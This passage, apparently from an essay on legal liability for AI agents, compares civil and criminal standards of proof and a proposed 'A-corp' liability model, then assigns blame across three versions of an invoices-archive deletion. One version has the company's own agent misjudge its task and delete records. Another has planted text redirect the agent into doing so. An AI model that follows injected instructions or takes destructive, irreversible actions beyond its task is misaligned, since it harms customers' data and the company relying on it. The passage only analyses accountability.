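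Civil and criminal courts also require different amounts of proof. The 73% chance that three matched log records correctly link the deleted contracts folder to one agent run might be enough to establish that link in a civil case, where many courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not. It would fall well short of the standard for a criminal conviction. Both courts would also need evidence that Maria intended the deletion or was careless, which the link to run 13 does not provide.

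An A-corp would settle part of this in advance by making the company responsible for whatever its agents did with its credential. Its owners would normally risk only their stake. Under existing law, courts can hold owners personally liable if the owners gave a company too little money to cover its obligations or used it to hide fraud, and limited liability would not protect an owner who ordered the wrongful act.

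Different people could therefore be responsible in the three versions of the invoices-archive deletion, even if all three left the same audit record. A thief would be responsible for using the stolen credential, though the company might still owe its customers something if it had stored the credential carelessly. If the company's own agent misjudged the task, the company would naturally be responsible for the loss. If planted text redirected the agent, the person who wrote it would bear much of the blame, but a customer who lost data could also ask why the company let an agent with permission to delete financial records read files from strangers.
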